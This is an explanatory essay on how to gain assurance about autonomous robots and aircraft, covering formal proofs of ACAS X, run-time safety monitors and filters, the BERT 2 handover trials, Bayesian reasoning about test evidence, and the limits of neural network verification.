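The best test of proofs about motion is a system that nobody designed to be easy to prove correct. One such system is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners. It tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its advice comes from a large table of scores, which a computer optimised to avoid collisions without alarming pilots unnecessarily.

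The table is far too large for a direct proof. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore worked in two stages. They first used KeYmaera to prove which positions and speeds make each piece of advice safe to follow. A computer then compared the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table with these safe regions.

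For pilots who take three seconds to react, the table gave advice outside the safe region at 2.3 per cent of the points, or about 15 billion, even though other advice would have been provably safe. The other 97.7 per cent weren't all safe, because they included situations in which no advice could be proved safe.

In one of the bad cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute while another, 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate. If both carry on, they will pass about 1,000 feet apart. ACAS X advises the pilot of the climbing aircraft not to climb, and the pilot reacts at once. That aircraft levels off while the other keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they are 67 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the way the table estimated horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve it.

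Many of the 15 billion cases were less serious than this, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to allow for one correction. The number of bad cases fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to respond. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

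The result doesn't prove that ACAS X is safe. The researchers proved the safe regions correct and then tested the table against them, and they call this second stage a thorough test, not a verification. They checked the points in the table but not the values that ACAS X calculates between them. They also assumed that ACAS X knows exactly where both aircraft are and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line.

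The ACAS X team had already found one of the faults the proof revealed, independently and by simulation. The proof's advantage was that it gave the researchers a standard for checking every point, which they could keep using when the table changed.

Later work has relaxed the assumption of straight flight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may turn, climb or descend, even in the worst possible direction. They proved that under certain conditions the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The proof still limits the other aircraft's acceleration, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a much more agile aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) still uses the original theorem, as an example of how to carry a proof over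 when engineers rewrite the model.

ACAS X also shows that a robot can't always be divided neatly into decisions and control. Choosing between "climb" and "descend" is a decision, but whether the choice is good depends almost entirely on speeds, distances and reaction times. Fisher's method could show that the program never gives advice it has classified as dangerous, but somebody would still have to do the harder work of determining which advice is dangerous.

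### Checking the robot while it runs

Every proof about a robot's motion depends on equations that may not fit the actual floor or weather. Run-time monitoring can check whether they fit while the robot is operating.

A tool can automatically turn many properties into small monitoring programs. One such property is that the robot must be stationary within two seconds of an order to stop. The monitor starts a timer when it receives the order. If it detects that the robot is stationary within two seconds, it goes back to waiting for the next order. Otherwise, it raises an alarm. The property needs a deadline because neither a monitor nor a test can disprove a claim that the robot will eventually stop.

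ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, produces monitors from a model that engineers have already proved safe. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, the monitor checks whether any run of the model leads from the robot's state before each step to its state after it. As long as every step passes, the proof covers the robot's actual behavior. The paper extends this method to robots whose sensors can't observe everything in the model.

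On the wet floor, such a monitor would detect a problem half a second after the robot starts to brake, when the model predicts a speed of 1.5 metres per second but the robot is still moving at 2. By then the wall is only 45 centimetres away and the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even though the monitor worked correctly. To prevent the collision, the monitor would have had to detect the poor braking earlier, perhaps at the previous corner.

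Engineers can also connect a monitor to a backup. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a switch hands control to a simple, trusted controller before the machine reaches a state from which it couldn't recover. The hospital robot's "safe" test could be such a switch. The proof holds for any acceleration the robot picks while the test succeeds, so the complex controller could even be a learned model that nobody can verify. The engineers only have to trust the switch, the brakes and the measurements that both depend on.

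### Fisher's objection and the reply

Fisher complained in 2021 about a "far too popular" approach in which developers build an autonomous system, let it act freely, and then use run-time verification to flag anything bad that it does or is about to do. As the wet floor example shows, an alarm is useless if no safe action is left. The monitor also can't detect why the program chose a dangerous action, which is what Fisher most wants to know about a decision-maker, so the program may keep making the same bad choice.

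Run-time assurance, which combines a monitor with a backup that can take control, addresses the first problem well. Engineers work out in advance how much time and space the backup needs, and the switch hands over control while enough of both remains. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes robot monitors that distinguish safe, warning and catastrophic states. The monitors intervene at the warning stage, and their designers use model checking to find out whether the robot could still reach a catastrophic state.

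Aircraft engineers have an industry standard for run-time assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a run-time assurance filter on an F-16 fighter jet. The filter uses a control barrier function, a number that measures how much room is left before the aircraft can no longer avoid danger, and changes any command that would make the number negative. For the hospital robot, d − v²/2b could serve as this number.

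Such filters have worked well in recent tests, but not reliably. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) tests a filter on an aircraft whose pilot shares control with an automatic assistant that develops faults. Without the filter, the faults increased the aircraft's tracking error by 8 to 77 per cent compared with the pilot flying alone. With the filter, the error stayed within 14 per cent of the pilot's own. In the worst case, the assistant overreacted so strongly that it made the aircraft unstable, and the filter turned a 77 per cent increase in error into a 13 per cent reduction.

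The filter was active between 67 and 100 per cent of the time when there was a fault. A backup that intervenes this often has become part of the normal controls, so engineers need to test how the aircraft flies with the filter on, as well as whether it switches on when it should.

A filter can also intervene constantly without making a robot measurably safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested one on small drones with poor satellite navigation. The filter made no statistically detectable difference to the rate of near mid-air collisions at any setting. At the most cautious setting, it overrode up to 100 per cent of the drone's choices because it allowed for such large position errors that it detected danger everywhere. An action that met the filter's safety condition was almost always available, but the filter either stayed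 inactive or disrupted the drone's learned behaviour without making it safer.

Choosing how far ahead a monitor should look for trouble is just as difficult. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared several settings. The monitor reacted too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead, and looking further gave it more time but could make it reject plans that were fine. In runs without faults, the false-rejection rate was 1 per cent at one step, 2 per cent at two, 8 per cent at four and 11 per cent at six, but fell back to 2 per cent at eight. I wouldn't read much into that last figure. The success rates are all close to multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six runs at each setting.

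Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when danger is rare. If a car faces real danger in one decision out of 10,000 and its monitor wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the harmless decisions, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for each real danger. A delivery robot might just make many pointless stops, but a car that stops unnecessarily on a motorway can cause a crash.

Engineers can set the alarm threshold statistically when they can't write down exactly what counts as dangerous. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does this by using simulated flights to calibrate a monitor that warns test pilots of trouble ahead. Suppose such a monitor gives each of 99 dangerous simulated flights a danger score, and engineers set the alarm at the fifth-lowest score. The chance that it misses the next dangerous flight is then at most 5 per cent, provided that this flight comes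 from the same mixture as the simulated ones. Fisher's complaint about probabilistic models applies to that condition. Test pilots fly partly to discover where an aircraft behaves differently from its simulation, and in those places the 5 per cent figure no longer holds.

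## What whole-robot tests add once the decision-maker is proved

In each of two studies, Fisher and his colleagues checked a machine by several methods and reported where the results disagreed. One machine was an unmanned aircraft that flew only in a simulator, and the other was a real robot that handed objects to people.

### The fuel level that stayed in memory

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) describes a BDI agent that takes over a pilot's decisions. The agent queries other programs in turn for the aircraft's position and fuel level, a route, messages from air traffic control and warnings about nearby aircraft. It then decides when to taxi, take off, change course and land.

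The researchers used AJPF to check the agent against 23 properties. Some came from the British Rules of the Air, and others from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before setting off.

Three of the rules say that an aircraft must turn right when it meets another head-on, that its commander must do everything possible to avoid a collision, and that it must not fly dangerously close to others. All three became the same formula:

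□(B intruder ⇒ ◊B emergency_avoid)

If the program believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it is in the "emergency avoid" phase of flight. Separate planning software then works out a route around the other aircraft, and the autopilot flies it. The researchers assumed that the sensor always detects the other aircraft and that the planner always finds a safe route, so they proved only that the program decides to avoid a collision.

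The researchers had already tried the agent in a flight simulator, and most of the properties held. One that failed required the agent to eventually delete every fuel level it stored. The agent received a fuel level three times per flight: before taxiing out, before the approach and before taxiing in. It deleted the last two but not the first. With two fuel levels in memory, it might have used the wrong one and approved a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel.

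The simulated flights had not revealed the violation because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. AJPF reported it in under six minutes. The researchers added one instruction, and AJPF then took almost two hours to confirm that the property held, because this time it had to complete the search.

A tester could have found the fault by sending the aircraft to an airport with barely enough fuel. That would have taken foresight, but so did the proof, because somebody had to think to write a property about deleting old fuel levels. The agent also had to have a current fuel level before it taxied, cruised or began its approach, but a program that stores an outdated level alongside the current one satisfies that requirement.

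### How close the two aircraft came

The Rules of the Air also require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from each other. A program's yes-or-no inputs contain no distances, so Webster and colleagues built an environment model that included them. In the model, another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height, and the sensor detects it 20,000 feet away. The unmanned aircraft turns right, passes it and turns back. AJPF confirmed that the two never came within 500 feet. The result held for every sensor range checked, from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

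In the same manoeuvre, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model and within 820 feet in the flight simulator. The researchers traced part of the difference to the turns, which were instant in the model but happened at 0.83 degrees per second in the simulator. When they added this turn rate to the model, the closest distance fell to 929 feet. They suspected that some of the remaining 109 feet came from the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn, but they didn't have the resources to model that.

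All three distances are above 500 feet, so the correction didn't change the verdict, but it could have in a tighter manoeuvre. If the first model had predicted 700 feet and had been wrong by the same 309 feet, AJPF would have reported that the aircraft obeyed the rule when they passed within 400 feet of each other. Running AJPF again would not have helped, because the mistake was in the model. The simulator is also a model, and the researchers had no real flight to compare it with.

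Making an environment model more realistic can make a check less thorough. If "aircraft ahead" is simply an input, the checker tries both yes and no. But if the input depends on the positions of two modelled aircraft that never meet head-on, the checker never tries yes. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different amounts of physical detail.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

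For the handover study, Webster and colleagues used a real robot, BERT 2, a humanoid with only an upper body. It picks up an object, such as a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person looks at the object, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pull. The researchers set a target success rate of 95 per cent for use in a factory and 60 per cent for use in a laboratory.

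Their formal model, about 300 lines long, covered the person, the robot and its sensors. They wrote it by hand instead of checking the robot's own code, and the checking tool calculated probabilities, so this wasn't the kind of proof about a separate decision-maker that Fisher recommends. But the simulator did run the robot's real code, and the study shows in unusual detail how physical trials can correct the other methods.

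| Evidence, in the order the researchers obtained it | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Formal model with guessed sensor reliability | 99.9995% |
| First simulations | 80 of 100 |
| Physical trials with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Simulations adjusted to match the trials | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Formal model with sensor failure rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| The same, with one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
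| The same, with dropped objects | 88.2% |
| The same, with software crashes | 88.0% |

The first formal model was far too optimistic. The modelled robot never dropped anything. The researchers had guessed that each of its sensors was right 95 per cent of the time, but the model let it keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so it almost always got the ones it needed.

The first simulations overestimated how often the robot would drop the object. The simulated robot dropped it about 20 per cent of the time, while the real one dropped it in only 3 of 100 trials without a person. The simulations also left out the sensor failures that caused 10 of the 12 failed handovers with volunteers. In seven of these, the robot did not register the person's pull, and in three the motion-tracking system lost the object. The robot dropped the object in the other two failed handovers.

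### Agreement after adjustment

After the trials, Webster and colleagues revised both models. In the simulator they used more realistic weights and materials, and made the tracking system lose the object in 3.1 per cent of readings. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, by trial and error, until the simulated robot missed pulls about as often as the robot in the trials.

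In the formal model, they replaced their guesses with the measured failure rates. This made almost no difference while the robot could keep taking readings. They had measured failures per handover, not per reading, so they changed the model to allow each sensor one reading per handover. The final result is then little more than a multiplication:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

The model's four factors are the chances that the robot registers the pull, that it tracks the object, that it doesn't drop the object and that its software doesn't crash. The first three come from the same trials that produced the 88 successes, so the model's result could hardly have been very different from the trials' result.

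Webster and colleagues conclude that the agreement gives more confidence in the result than the trials alone. It shows that they had accounted for the failures they saw. But both models were fitted to the trials, so the agreement partly results from the fitting. A stronger test would be to predict the success rate for a new object or for untrained people, and then run the trials.

The researchers acknowledge that the match makes the simulator look more accurate than it is. For example, it lost track of the object in 4.2 per cent of handovers, compared with 3.1 per cent in the trials. They also average the three success rates to 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1. That margin measures only how closely the methods agree. With only 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80 to 93 per cent. The range should perhaps be wider, since one volunteer had four of the 12 failures and four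 volunteers had none.

The researchers concluded that BERT 2 met the 60 per cent target but missed the 95 per cent one. The trials were enough to justify this, because a robot with a true success rate of 95 per cent would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of failing 12 or more times in 100 independent trials. The original formal model would have led to the opposite conclusion about the 95 per cent target.

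The simulations revealed a crash that the physical trials had not. In one of the 500 adjusted runs, the robot's control code crashed because its motion-planning software did not respond in time, which the programmers had not written code to handle. If the real robot crashed equally often, 100 trials would have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Each simulation took about 69 seconds, so the researchers could complete 500 in less than ten hours. They warned that the crash might never happen on the real robot, whose computer may be under a different load, but a modest number of extra physical trials couldn't rule it out.

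### The check that trusted the sensors

The researchers also tested other requirements, without trying to make the methods agree.

| Requirement | Formal model | Simulations passed | Physical trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. If the person is not ready, don't hand over | 100% | 53 of 53 | never arose |
| 3. If the person is ready, hand over | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| 5. Always release the object, decide not to, or time out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
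| 7. Start at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| 8. Move the hand slowly within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | never arose | 90 of 90 |

Requirement 3 has a perfect score in simulation and a 10 per cent failure rate in the trials. The difference comes from how the researchers defined "ready". In the trials, they judged readiness by watching what the person did, while in simulation an automatic check counted the person as ready only if the robot's sensors detected it. When a sensor missed a pull, the check counted the person as not ready and scored the robot as correct for keeping hold of the object.

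The same definition inflated the score for requirement 2. The simulated person always did everything necessary, but the check recorded the person as "not ready" in 53 cases and counted each one as a pass for the robot.

A proof in terms of the program's beliefs has the same limitation as the simulation's check. Even if the program hands over the object every time it believes the person is ready, as in the 446 passes, the person may not always receive it. People received the object in only 88 of 98 trials.

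Requirement 2 matters more for safety, because a robot that lets go too early could drop a heavy object on someone's foot. The trials provided no evidence about this requirement, because every volunteer was ready every time. For the same reason, the sensors could not have wrongly reported that someone was ready. Webster and colleagues nevertheless set the rate of such errors to zero in the formal model, because they had seen none. The model's 100 per cent result therefore depends on an assumption that the trials could not have tested.

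The trials revealed a safety problem. In 20 of 98 trials, the robot exceeded its speed limit at the start, presumably because of its arm's position. The same problem occurred in 63 of 500 simulation runs. The formal model didn't include speed, so it could not have revealed this, and neither could a proof about when to release an object. The researchers recommended a speed limit for the robot's return to its starting position.

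Even the physical checks of speed and distance relied on the robot's own sensors. The researchers advise using independent sensors in real assessments, because a robot that misjudges its distance from a person will also misreport it.

### How much do clean trials add?

Suppose engineers believe, with probability p, that a robot is free of a particular fault. If the fault is present, each trial has a chance q of exposing it. A robot without the fault never fails because of it, and a robot with the fault gets through n trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is free of the fault after n clean trials is

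p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ)

If the engineers start out 90 per cent sure and run 3,000 clean trials, the result depends heavily on q:

| Chance that one trial exposes the fault | Probability that the robot is free of it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 32,768 | 90.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90.0% |

The middle row shows the hospital robot's missing condition, assuming each trial is a random sequence of five cycles. Three thousand such trials would add less than one percentage point, whereas AJPF could find the fault or rule it out in at most 80 steps. By contrast, BERT 2's difficulty with gentle pulls ruined about 7 per cent of handovers, so 50 trials would miss it only about one time in 40. A proof about the decision-maker would not have covered it.

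Because p has to describe the whole robot, proving the decision-maker correct is not enough to justify starting with a high p and skipping most of the trials. The robot is free of dangerous faults only if its sensors, control layer and hardware are too.

For example, suppose the engineers are 50 per cent sure of the decision-maker and 60 per cent sure of everything else, and treat these as independent. They are then 30 per cent sure of the whole robot, and a proof that removed all doubt about the decision-maker would raise this to 60 per cent at most. If any remaining fault would appear in one trial in 1,000, then 3,000 clean trials would make them 97 per cent sure with the proof and 90 per cent sure without it. If it would appear in only one trial in a million, the same trials would leave them at about 60 per cent even with the proof, and they would need more evidence about the rest of the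 robot to become surer.

### Proved, perfect and possibly perfect

A proof doesn't remove all doubt about the decision-maker. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure. They note that software with a valid proof can still fall short of this, because the proof may rest on a flawed specification.

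Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple software that engineers have analysed very thoroughly. They admit nobody has much experience estimating such numbers.

They were interested in systems with a backup, such as the one that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it is perfect. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software. Either can shut the reactor down, so a dangerous failure occurs only if both fail.

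Engineers can't usually multiply the failure rates of two such systems, because the situations that defeat one are often difficult for the other too. Littlewood and Rushby show that engineers can instead multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent property of the backup, so it doesn't depend on which emergency arises. Suppose the main system fails in 1 emergency in 1,000 and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail is then at most 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add another 1 in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a wrong requirement.

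A proof is therefore worth much more in a backup than in a decision-maker that runs the whole robot. Perfect decision-making can't make up for a faulty sensor or control layer, but a proved emergency stop may prevent a collision whatever caused the danger. This works only if the stop has its own sensor, because a fault in a shared one, such as a dusty scanner, can disable both the decision-maker and the stop.

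Littlewood and Rushby also describe a backup that failed because of its requirements. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. Both had known faults, and the one in use could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

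Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistake in the requirements for judging whether a fuel computer was healthy. They recommend that monitors check what matters to the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel is in each tank, instead of whether each component meets its own specification.

### Prior confidence on the road

The formula for clean trials needs a value for p, and people who want a car approved may be tempted to choose a generous one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) limits the effect of such choices with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a belief that they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that a driverless car meets a certain safety target. The method then uses whichever set of detailed beliefs consistent with this statement gives the least favourable result.

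Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, in which cars had to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Zhao's team set the car designers' target as a car 100 times safer than a human driver.

| Confidence before road testing that the cars meet the target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
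| 10% | 476 million |

Confidence from outside the road tests can therefore reduce or increase the number of test miles required by about 200 million. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence will ask for seven times as many miles as one who starts with 90 per cent, even though both reason correctly.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a high starting figure could come from simple safety systems, separate from the learned software, that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify these systems by conventional methods, then ask what fraction of similar systems, proved free of safety faults in a similar way, really were free of them after long use. That fraction measures the value of a proof, but estimating it requires a long record of comparable systems.

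High starting confidence in a car can increase the number of miles needed to support a safety claim after a death. After one death, the assessor with 90 per cent confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles. One who started by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. A car that meets such a strict target would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that it doesn't meet the target.

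The method also gives a partial answer to how much an old version's miles count towards a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The requirement is higher because the assessor was 90 per cent confident that the old version met its target, but is only 80 per cent sure that the new one is no worse.

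In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but many operational records show only that it failed, not which way. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

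It can be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on their model. Similarly, whenever BERT 2 didn't let go, its sensor readings couldn't show whether it had correctly held on or missed a pull, so the researchers also reviewed video recordings.

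Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for releasing vehicles in stages. A company would start with limited use, to keep the risk low while it has little evidence, and expand as safe operation justifies more confidence. This suits a robot with a proved decision-maker, because the first stages would mainly test the parts that the proof doesn't cover. The people near the first robots would still bear some of the risk.

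### Evidence and reassurance

Fisher remarked that practical tests often give users and regulators more confidence. He offered no data for this, but it may well be true. Whether that added confidence is justified depends on what the tests could have revealed.

A test provides evidence of safety only if an unsafe robot is more likely to fail it than a safe one. Suppose a company invites the public to watch its hospital robot cross an empty corridor. The fault that makes the robot reverse into people can't appear there, so q is zero and the formula gives p again, however many times the robot crosses. Visitors may feel reassured, but they have no new evidence about whether the robot has that fault.

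The handover trials, by contrast, could lower people's confidence as well as raise it, so a regulator would have had a reason beyond reassurance to ask for them. Anyone who believed the first formal model would have expected almost every handover to succeed, and would have had good reason to trust the robot less after seeing 12 fail.

The trials could still reassure people too much. The volunteers had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and the researchers told them to try to succeed. Eight of the ten had experience in robotics. A video of the 88 successful handovers might persuade a factory worker that the robot was reliable, but the trials provided no evidence about workers who are untrained, distracted or in a hurry.

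Driving records can also reassure people about things the records don't prove, as we saw with the figures for deaths. Even so, according to Zhao and colleagues, companies' road testing was important evidence in US congressional hearings on driverless cars.

Webster and colleagues made the aircraft's decision-making safer by fixing the fuel fault, but a passenger who heard about the fault might trust the aircraft less. A survey of how safe people feel therefore can't replace an assessment of the evidence, but it can show whether people will use the robot, which a company also needs to know.

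Once engineers have proved the decision-maker correct, they would learn more from physical trials with worn sensors, unusual starting positions and people who don't follow the instructions than from trials that repeat its easiest choices. With BERT 2, for example, they could ask volunteers to look away or let go just as the robot offers them the table leg.

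## When the decision-maker is a learned model

Engineers can prove a decision-maker correct only if they can pick it out from the rest of the robot and a computer can search it. Many recent robots don't have a decision-maker like that. In these robots, a neural network turns camera images into movements, and nobody wrote the rule that makes it stop for one object and drive past another.

In 2014, Fisher had only anecdotal information about how many robots make their choices in a separate program, and the research literature provides only indirect evidence. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to autonomous robots. Only 31 of them applied these methods to a learned component. The yearly number of such papers has been rising since 2018, but it was still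 no higher than six in 2024.

These initial results count papers, so they show what researchers verify rather than what companies build. Azaiez and colleagues think that most robots, if not all, contain some form of AI. If so, most of this research proved properties of the robots' other parts. The papers on learned components used formal control synthesis much more often. In this method, a tool generates a controller from a specification instead of checking one afterwards.

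### From camera to movement

In end-to-end driving, engineers train one network to turn sensor data into the path the car should follow. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes such a network, which runs ten times a second. Its designers plan to add a slower reasoning model but haven't trained it yet.

A vision-language-action model also takes instructions in ordinary language. It combines an image-processing network with a language model, and produces movements for an arm or a path for a vehicle. Some driving versions, such as Alpamayo, also produce a reasoning trace, a text that gives reasons for the path. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) write in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that these models are far too large and complex for existing verification tools.

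An engineer who wanted to isolate a decision in such a system could look in four places:

- **The plan.** In an older design, a language model only picks from a list of ready-made actions, such as "go to the door", and other software carries them out. The list of chosen actions is a decision that a program can check.
- **The reasoning trace.** This looks like the readable reasons that Fisher wants from a BDI agent, but the model might write "slowing for the cyclist" and produce a path that doesn't slow down. *AutoE2E* points out that researchers mostly assume the trace matches the action and don't check.
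- **The numbers inside the network.** Just before the part that produces movement, the network has condensed the images and the instruction into a list of numbers. Engineers can cut the network there, but the numbers have no agreed meaning.
- **The output.** Another program can compare the proposed movement with a rule, whatever produced it.

A research model's trace also may not show how a car makes its decisions. These models are usually too large for a vehicle's computer, so developers train a smaller network to imitate them. Even if somebody showed that the large model's trace gave its real reasons, the smaller network might choose the same paths by a different process.

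### What a proof about a network establishes

Neural network verification starts with a set of inputs P and a set of bad outputs Q. For a network N, the tool tries to settle whether

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

The engineers check whether any allowed input leads to a bad output. If none does, they have proved that the output stays within bounds for every allowed input.

Suppose a tiny network sets the hospital robot's speed s, in metres per second, from the distance d to the nearest object, in metres:

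h₁ = max(0, d)
h₂ = max(0, d − 0.2)
s = h₁ − h₂

The engineers want to prove that s never exceeds 0.5 when something is within 1 metre. For d between 0 and 1, h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.8. The speed is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, which isn't good enough. This estimate is too pessimistic because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single distance produces both. The tool can get a better estimate by splitting the range:

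| Distance | Largest h₁ | Smallest h₂ | Speed is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 m | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 to 1 m | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The three rows cover every distance up to a metre, so the property is proved. (The speed never actually exceeds 0.2.)

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each unit of the form max(0, …) is either at zero or above it, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid checking most of them by finding bounds that rule out many at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

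### How large a network can be

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on five sets of problems show where the limits are:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
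|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | A range of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | Every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | The camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 1 |
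| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel value changes by up to 1 to 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |

ACAS Xu, a relative of the ACAS X system, is the most encouraging example of verifying a learned decision-maker. Its networks take five numbers about two aircraft and choose a turn, which is a decision in Fisher's sense. Some checks of these networks originally took days, but three tools can now settle every one in under two minutes. The 47 disproved properties are also useful, because each comes with an input for which the network violates it.

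A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for the large image classifier but failed to settle 77 problems about vision transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller, though the organisers had removed the easy problems from that set. This matters for robots because language models are also built on transformers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition, so its success needs confirming. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, and the tool in fourth place gave 94.

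Proof is even harder when the robot takes instructions in ordinary language. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a checker which treats a language model as a black box may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible instructions that are ten pieces long. Proof becomes practical only if engineers restrict the instructions to a set with a simple logical description, which means the robot no longer accepts everything people might tell it.

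*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of one step of the calculation in early layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word 21 per cent of the time. GPT-2 is old and small, and a changed word may be harmless in a story, but it could send a robot to a different room.

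### Robust and wrong

Most of the image properties in the competition concern robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the network's output. Proving robustness doesn't prove that the output is correct. A network that outputs "drive on" for every image is perfectly robust, and a tool could prove this quickly.

The vision transformers are a less extreme example, classifying only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. If a network mistakes a truck for a ship, a robustness proof shows that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of that picture.

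The range of inputs a proof covers can also be tiny compared with the range a robot encounters. A robot driving at 1 metre per second moves its camera 0.01 millimetres in a hundred-thousandth of a second, so the proofs about indoor objects cover almost none of the views it will have while crossing a room. A small change in the input should also sometimes change the decision, for instance when a few pixels show a distant child.

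Engineers can train networks so that their robustness is easier to prove, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report that one classifier design classified 84 per cent of images correctly when its training allowed for changes of 2/255 in each pixel value. A tool could prove the answer robust for 66 per cent of images. When the training allowed for changes of 8/255, those figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

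The useful proofs are about networks like ACAS Xu, which take a few physical measurements as input and for which people can define a bad output. Designers who want certainty about a robot with cameras have to find or create a part of the robot with these properties.

### Learned perception and a symbolic agent

Fisher recommended one such design at the end of his 2021 talk. Machine learning would handle pattern recognition and adaptation, and a symbolic agent, such as a BDI program, would make the decisions and explain them. A network might turn camera images into the belief `person_near`, and the agent would decide whether to reverse.

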